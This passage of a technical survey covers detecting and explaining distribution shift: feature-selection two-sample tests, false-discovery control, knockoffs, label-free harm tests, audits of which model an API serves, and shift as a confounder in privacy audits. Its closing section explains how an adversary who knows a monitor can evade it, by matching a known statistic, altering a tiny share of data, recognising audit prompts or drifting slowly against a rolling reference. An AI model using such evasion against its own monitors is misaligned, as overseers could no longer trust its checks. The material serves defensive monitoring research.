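Mitsuzawa and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data with 20 features, two of which differed, and 200 points per sample. In most settings, aggregation did about as well as choosing λ with knowledge of the correct answer. In one setting, the two features kept the same marginal distributions but became exact copies of each other. Both versions found them, while a method that compares marginal distributions found neither. In another setting, only the shape of the two features' distributions changed, from normal to Laplace. Aggregation reached an F1 of about 0.87 with 600 points per sample, while the single split needed 1,200.

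They also applied aggregation to a simulated water network with 33 pressure sensors, comparing the week before a pipe began to leak with the week after. Aggregation selected five sensors, and the one with by far the highest weight was close to the leak. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one leak. Hourly readings depend on each other, so the permutation p-values used in the selection were not valid.

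Wang, Dey and Xie (2023), in *Variable Selection for Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, fix the number of selected features, k, in advance. They look for weights that maximize MMD² minus a multiple of its estimated variance, with at most k weights different from zero. The kernel determines which shifts they can find:

- A sum of single-feature kernels responds only to changes in marginal distributions.
- The square of such a sum also responds to changes in the relation between two features.
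- A Gaussian kernel responds to any change in the joint distribution of up to k features.

Finding the best set of features is NP-hard even for the simple sum, so Wang and colleagues developed an exact algorithm and approximations. The other two kernels are more flexible, which makes the search harder, and Wang and colleagues use a heuristic search for them.

They proved that the amount of training data needed depends mainly on k. For the Gaussian kernel, it grows with k·log(d/k), where d is the number of features, so with k = 20, going from 100 to 10,000 features requires only about four times as much data. In simulations with 100 features, 20 of which differed, selecting features increased the power of MMD.

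### False discoveries

A false discovery is a listed feature that has not shifted, according to the method's own definition of a shift. The false discovery rate is the average share of false discoveries in the list, counting an empty list as zero. None of the four methods above limits this rate.

Wang and colleagues run a valid permutation test on held-out data, but it tests all the selected features together. If a list contains one strongly shifted feature and nine unchanged ones, the test will probably reject the null hypothesis, correctly, even though 90% of the list is wrong. The permutation tests of Mitsuzawa and colleagues have the same limitation. Mitsuzawa and colleagues also use the p-values to choose λ, so the chosen p-value is invalid even for the list as a whole. DataFix and FSL-Net do not compute p-values.

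The simplest method with a guarantee is to run a KS test on each feature and apply a Bonferroni correction. The chance that the resulting list includes any feature whose marginal distribution did not change is at most 5%.

### Post-selection inference

Picking the features that look most different and then testing them on the same data produces too many false positives. Post-selection inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with datasets that would have led to the same selection.

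Suppose neither of two independent features has shifted, but their standardized differences happen to be 2.2 and 1.8. The user picks the larger one. Its ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.014. Given that it was the larger of the two, the p-value is

1 − Φ(2.2)² ≈ 0.028

A common shortcut also treats the other feature's value as fixed, so that the selected difference had to be above 1.8. The p-value is then

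P(Z > 2.2) / P(Z > 1.8) ≈ 0.39

where Z is a standard normal variable. The shortcut still controls false positives, but it makes real shifts much harder to detect. Lim, Yamada and colleagues (2019), in *More Powerful Selective Kernel Tests for Feature Selection*, call this over-conditioning. They use a bootstrap with several sample sizes to condition only on the selection itself.

*Post Selection Inference with Incomplete Maximum Mean Discrepancy Estimator* (2018), one of the methods that Lim and colleagues extend, measures the MMD of each feature separately, selects k features, and tests each of them conditional on that selection. Its guarantee concerns marginal distributions, so it cannot find a replayed sensor whose marginal distribution is unchanged.

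The guarantee also applies to each selected feature separately, not to the list as a whole. Suppose a user selects 20 features, of which two have shifted, and tests each at level 0.05. If the tests are independent and detect both shifted features, on average about 25% of the features they flag will not have shifted. Keeping this share low requires a further correction for multiple tests.

### Knockoffs

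Knockoffs limit the false discovery rate directly. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) describes them as artificial copies of each feature that serve as controls. The user keeps only features that are clearly more important than their copies.

1. Generate a copy of every feature without using the sample labels. Swapping any features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all 2d columns unchanged.
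2. Train a domain classifier on all 2d columns. For each feature, let W_j be its importance minus the importance of its copy.
3. Choose a target rate, such as 10%, and find the smallest t > 0 for which

(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t)

is at most the target. List the features with W_j ≥ t.

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, it is interchangeable with its copy, and W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. With 30 features above t and two below −t, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%. This works for any importance measure that treats features and copies alike.

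Because of the 1 in the numerator, the list at a target of 10% is either empty or has at least ten features. Knockoffs are therefore well suited to genetic studies, where thousands of features may matter, but not to an industrial plant where only two or three sensors have changed.

In a two-sample problem, the guarantee covers features whose distribution conditional on all the other features has not changed. Kulinski and colleagues use the same null hypothesis. A correct list may therefore include the unaltered neighbours of a replayed sensor, because the replay can change their conditional distributions.

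Lee and colleagues proved that no useful test of this hypothesis exists without assumptions. Knockoffs assume that the user knows the joint distribution of the features. *Transfer learning in genome-wide association studies with knockoffs* (2021) notes that algorithms can construct approximate knockoffs when this distribution is unknown. According to *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018), the false discovery rate then rises in proportion to the errors in the estimated distribution of each feature given the others.

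If both densities are positive everywhere, the user needs to know only p to generate the copies. The ratio q(x)/p(x) does not depend on features with unchanged full conditionals, so if those features are interchangeable with their copies under p, they are also interchangeable under q. A user with a large archive of normal data could use it to learn how to generate the copies.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses knockoffs to find the features behind a change in p(y|x). It starts from a Lasso model of the change, but Lasso can select the wrong features when features are correlated or the new sample is small. The method's guarantee does not cover changes in the distribution of the features.

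The table compares what the methods guarantee.

| Method | What it limits | What counts as a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| KS tests with Bonferroni correction | Chance of any false discovery | Feature with an unchanged marginal |
| Post-selection MMD tests | False-positive rate of each selected feature | Feature with an unchanged marginal |
| Knockoffs, with a known feature distribution | Average share of false discoveries | Feature with an unchanged full conditional |
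| Wang and colleagues | False-positive rate of one joint test | Rejecting when p = q |
| Mitsuzawa and colleagues, DataFix, FSL-Net | Nothing | – |

### Why a high F1 score is not a guarantee

F1 combines false discoveries and missed features, so lists with similar scores can contain very different errors. If ten features have shifted, a list of 12 that includes all ten has an F1 of 0.91, although 17% of the list is wrong. A list of eight correct features has an F1 of 0.89 and no false discoveries, but it misses two shifted features.

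Precision also depends on how many features have shifted. Suppose a method finds every shifted feature and wrongly lists 0.1% of the others. In the dog DNA data with 5% of the features altered, it would list 9,924 altered features and about 189 unaltered ones, for an F1 of 0.99. If only one feature had shifted, the same method would list that feature and about 198 others, for an F1 of 0.01. Every query sample in the benchmark had altered features, so the scores do not measure how often a method lists features when nothing has shifted.

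An average F1 describes only the datasets and alterations that the researchers chose, whereas a guarantee such as the one the Bonferroni correction provides holds for any pair of distributions that meets its assumptions. The researchers picked the altered features at random and changed them all in the same way, but in practice a fault may affect neighbouring sensors to different degrees.

A user of DataFix or FSL-Net can still limit the chance of reporting any features when nothing has shifted by first running a permutation test of p = q and reporting a list only if the test rejects. To check individual features, the user can set aside half the data before making the list. Let S be the set of features not on the list. For each listed feature j, the user runs a permutation test on the held-out half to compare the joint distribution of S and j in the two samples, and keeps j only if the test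 rejects. The level of each test is 0.05 divided by the length of the list.

If S has the same distribution in both samples, there is at most a 5% chance that this keeps any feature that could rejoin S without causing a shift. In the example where only x₁ rises, this would usually remove x₂ from the list, even if DataFix had discarded x₂ first. But if S still contains a shifted feature, every one of these tests may reject, even for features that did not shift.

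## What a detected shift does and does not tell an operator

Even a correct list of shifted features does not show whether the shift matters. Rejecting p = q means the inputs have changed, but a model that uses them may work as well as before.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Even the largest possible shift can be harmless. In the Titanic data, the row counter separates the two samples perfectly, but a model that ignores the counter makes the same predictions with or without the shift. Singh and colleagues simulated a smaller shift, in which one feature's mean fell by 0.7 standard deviations. An ideal domain classifier that saw only this feature would be right 64% of the time. The feature had no effect on the target, and the deployed model did not use it, but KS tests, Kulinski and colleagues' score statistic and a kernel test of conditional independence all flagged the feature.

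A small shift can greatly increase a model's error rate. Suppose a medical model misreads every image from one type of scanner and no others, and that scanner's share of the images rises from 1% to 3%. The error rate triples, but the total variation distance (TV) between the old and new images may be only 0.02. Even the ideal domain classifier would be right 51% of the time, and an accuracy test would need about 15,500 held-out points to detect the shift with a power of 0.8.

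If the relation between features and target stays the same, TV does limit the damage. Let e(x) be the probability that the model errs at x. Since e(x) lies between 0 and 1,

|E_q[e(x)] − E_p[e(x)]| ≤ TV

so the error rate can rise by at most TV. However, a classifier two-sample test gives only a lower bound on TV, so a failure to reject doesn't guarantee that the damage is small. If p(y|x) changes too, the error rate can rise to 100% without any change in the inputs.

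### Tests that need no new labels

An operator often gets the correct answers for new data late or never, so they cannot measure the model's current accuracy. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) propose an indirect test called the Detectron, which needs labelled reference data and m unlabelled query points.

1. Train a new classifier in the same way as the deployed model, but also reward it for contradicting the deployed model on the query points. Give each query point a weight of 1/(m + 1), so that contradicting the model on all of them is worth less than getting one more training point right.
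2. Set aside the query points on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier to contradict the model on the rest. Use at most five classifiers.
3. Compute the share of query points on which at least one classifier contradicts the deployed model.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a hundred times with m unused reference points in place of the query points. Reject if the share from step 3 exceeds the 95th percentile of these results.

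If the training data determine the answers on the query points, a classifier can't give different answers there without doing worse on the training data. If a classifier can easily disagree with the model on those points, that suggests the model's predictions there are guesses. The test still sets its threshold under the null hypothesis p = q. A second version of the test compares how uncertain the classifiers' average predictions are on the two sets of points.

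The table shows power at a significance level of 0.05 with 10 and 50 query points. The shifts were from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, between tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and between heart-disease records from different health systems.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Tissue, 10 / 50 | Heart disease, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2ST | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.98 |
| MMD, deep kernel | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.09 / 0.27 |
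| KS tests, label classifier's outputs | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.46 |
| Ordinary ensemble, uncertainty | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.82 | 0.13 / 0.64 |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 0.35 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 |

The Detectron's advantage is largest with few points, partly because it does not need to split the query sample. The C2ST nearly matches the Detectron on the heart-disease records with 50 patients but does no better than chance on CIFAR-10.1.

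The deployed models did worse after all three shifts, so the table shows that the Detectron detects harmful shifts but not whether it also flags harmless ones. Its threshold is set for the case p = q, which doesn't guarantee that a harmless shift will go unflagged. The test also cannot detect a change in p(y|x) alone, even a harmful one, because its classifiers don't use query labels. Ginsberg and colleagues add that the test may fail if the type of model is a poor match for the problem.

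Another approach is to test whether the model uses its inputs differently. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calls such a change an explanation shift. The user computes the model's feature attributions, such as Shapley values, for every reference and query point and runs a C2ST on the attributions instead of the features. The test needs no query labels, and its null hypothesis is that the attributions have the same distribution in both samples.

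For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is

w_j · (x_j − E_p[x_j])

where w_j is the feature's weight. A feature the model ignores has a value of zero at every point, so the Titanic row counter could not trigger an alarm. But the test can still reject when nothing has gone wrong. If a model adds two independent, normally distributed features, and one rises by 0.5 while the other falls by 0.5, both attributions shift although the predictions have the same distribution as before. Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift is a more sensitive indicator of changes in model behaviour than tests on the data alone. A change in behaviour can also be the right response to new inputs.

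The same caution applies to changes in a model's average prediction. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) divides such a change among subgroups of the data. In a breast cancer dataset, a random forest's predicted rate of malignancy was 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. A rise in the share of cases with at most two normal nucleoli explained most of the fall. That rise could mean that later patients were healthier, in which case an accurate model should predict fewer malignancies.

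### Tests that use new labels

With labels from both samples, the user can test for a loss of performance directly. Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, looks for subgroups in which a model has become much worse. Let Z_p(x) be the model's average loss at x under the reference relation between features and target, and Z_q(x) its average loss under the query relation. The overall change in loss is

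E_q[Z_q] − E_p[Z_p] = ( E_q[Z_p] − E_p[Z_p] ) + E_q[Z_q − Z_p]

The term in brackets comes from the change in inputs and the last term from the change in p(y|x). SHIFT tests each change separately. The null hypothesis is that the change raises the loss by at most τ in every subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of each population. The user chooses τ and ε beforehand. To avoid testing infinitely many subgroups, SHIFT uses half the data to find the subgroup that seems worst affected and the other half to test it.

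If this test rejects, a second stage tests possible explanations. For each candidate set of features, the null hypothesis is that a shift in those features alone accounts for the loss, up to τ. SHIFT lists the sets for which this second test does not reject. The data have not ruled out the listed sets as explanations, and the list may be long when there is little data.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved the model from an academic hospital to one serving a different population, its accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. The main suspected cause was the number of emergency visits. The two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently, and after the researchers corrected it, the test for harm from changed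 inputs no longer rejected its null hypothesis. This is strong evidence for the method, because they confirmed the explanation outside the test.

A model trained on Nebraska census data to predict public health insurance lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. Updating it only for the subgroup and demographic features that SHIFT found raised its AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 for full retraining. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

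SGShift, the knockoff-based method from *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, asks which features a model would have to treat differently. It keeps the old model's output h(x) fixed and learns a correction from labelled query data. In its simplest form this is

g( E_q[y | x] ) = h(x) + Σ_j δ_j·x_j

where g puts the average target on the same scale as h, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no target. A Lasso penalty sets most δ_j to zero, and the null hypothesis for feature j is δ_j = 0. The simple version needs the old model and labelled query data. A second version also uses labelled reference data, because a model that was already wrong before the shift could otherwise make δ_j nonzero even though p(y|x) has not changed.

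In simulations based on three medical datasets, the researchers changed the effect of a few features and scored each method by how well it ranked those features above the rest. SGShift with knockoffs had an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for three other methods. However, the simulated changes were added to the target's average on the scale of g, the same form SGShift assumes. In 87 cases from real census data where a model trained on one US state did worse in another, a correction using fewer than half of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance. Many corrections needed fewer than 5%.

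### Checking which model an API serves

Users of a commercial language model usually reach it through an API, which returns text but doesn't show which model wrote it. A provider could save money by serving a compressed or cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such a substitution as a two-sample problem. The reference sample is a set of responses from the published model, and the query sample is the API's responses to the same prompts. The paper compares them using MMD with a kernel that counts the positions at which two responses to a prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word).

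With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one of Meta's Llama models, in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model, did.

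A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On programming tasks, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints had a large MMD but similar accuracy, often because both failed in different ways. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three unofficial resellers, points out that passing doesn't prove honesty, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

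Other tests compare different things. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one API response per prompt and finds its rank among many responses from a reference model. If the API serves the same model, all ranks are equally likely. In the paper's experiments, this test had more power than MMD for the same number of API requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares an API with itself at an earlier date, under the null hypothesis that the model's parameters have not changed.

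Honest providers also change a model's output, for example by choosing a different temperature (which controls how random the text is), penalising repetition or adding instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the broader null hypothesis that the API serves the advertised model in any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. It computes how improbable each response is under the advertised model, chooses the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical, and counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. It calculates the 95th percentile of this count for each legitimate configuration and uses the highest as the threshold.

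Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints with 200 requests per audit, and the false-positive rate was at most 6.9% at each. When they simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with another model, the median power was 0.99 across 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and request type. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, power on long responses never exceeded 0.07. The kernel and rank tests had zero power against the main substitutes when their thresholds also had to cover every legitimate configuration. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, but the result still shows how much power a test can lose when its null hypothesis is broad.

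### Shift as a confounder in privacy audits

In a membership-inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular text or image. Researchers evaluate attacks on items known to be in the training data (members) and others known not to be. If the two groups come from different distributions, an attack can succeed by using that difference alone, with no information from the model.

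Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* using "blind" classifiers, which are in effect domain classifiers that separate members from non-members without querying the model. The simplest looks for dates in the text, and others use single words or short phrases. The blind classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets tested, of which the table shows six. "Members found at 5%" is the share of members identified when the attack wrongly labels 5% of non-members as members.

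| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events from 2023 on. Checking for dates alone finds 52.3% of the members. Wording can change even within a month. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template.

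Some of the margins are tiny, and the BookMIA result depends on how the data are split. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books on one side of the split, the blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.803, below that of the best attack. The results show that these datasets cannot establish that a model leaks its training data, but they don't rule out leakage.

A blind classifier can also serve as a control. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats each audit on a model trained on entirely different data. Any success on that model must come from distribution shift, so only the extra accuracy on the real target counts as evidence that it was trained on the audited data.

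Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) try to remove the effect of the shift in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*. Their audit gives a lower bound on μ, a measure of how much a model reveals about individual training records. For an image classifier, the bound was 0.76 with suitable non-members (records not used in training) but 1.51 when the non-members were images with altered brightness. Yang and colleagues estimate the attack scores that suitable non-members would have received and subtract an allowance for error, which lowers the bound to 0.42. The correction assumes that non-members with the same image features have the same distribution of attack scores in both populations. It also assumes that the allowance covers the estimation error, which Yang and colleagues call a strong assumption that may be difficult to verify.

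Shift causes a similar problem in road tests of self-driving cars, where a new software version may look better only because it met easier traffic. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, use a C2ST to check whether two sets of drives are comparable. If the shift is moderate, they find which kinds of situation have become more or less frequent and reweight the drives that involve them. This works only if their description of each drive includes everything about the traffic that affects performance.

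### An adversary who knows the test

No test can detect fake readings that follow p exactly, and a test of compressed data misses any change that the compression removes. If the test compares the average of a fixed function h, an attacker who knows h can add points with high and low values of h so that the average stays the same. Retraining the domain classifier on each query sample makes this harder, because the attacker then doesn't know h in advance.

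Another option is to alter only a small share ρ of the data. The chance that a query sample of n independent points contains no altered point is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, and such a sample is no different from an honest one. For any test at level α,

power ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

With 200 points and ρ = 0.1%, no test at level 0.05 can have power above about 23%. A dishonest API provider would save almost no money by substituting a model at that rate, but one false reading at the right moment could be enough for a saboteur. In Mei and colleagues' audits of short responses, power against one substitute model was 0.73 when that model answered 25% of the requests, 0.33 at 10% and 0.09 at 5%.

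A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can serve the advertised model for those prompts only. The auditor's sample then comes from the advertised model even if other customers receive a different one. Prompts that resemble ordinary use are harder to recognise.

A monitoring system that keeps updating its reference sample can miss slow changes. Suppose an operator compares each week's 1,000 readings with the previous week's, and an attacker raises the mean by 0.02 standard deviations a week. Over 50 weeks the mean rises by one standard deviation. If the operator runs one-sided tests of the mean with a Bonferroni correction for the 50 comparisons, the chance of any alarm is at most about 21%. A comparison with the first week's readings would make the change obvious, but it would also pick up natural changes during the year.

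A two-sample test uses only the two samples, so it cannot distinguish a natural shift from a hostile one if both produce the same distribution q. If the drive belt between two machines comes off and each machine keeps running with its usual variation, their sensors become independent, just as they would after a replay attack. To tell which happened, an operator needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the belt, or an assumption about how natural and hostile shifts differ. When Kulinski and colleagues allowed for natural drift, their normal model missed most attacks on real time series.

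Mei and colleagues' list of legitimate configurations is an assumption of this kind. An honest provider whose configuration is not on the list can look dishonest. One provider openly added its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. A dishonest provider can also cut costs in ways the list allows. The list includes versions of the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter, whereas Gao and colleagues treat 4-bit compression as a deviation to detect.
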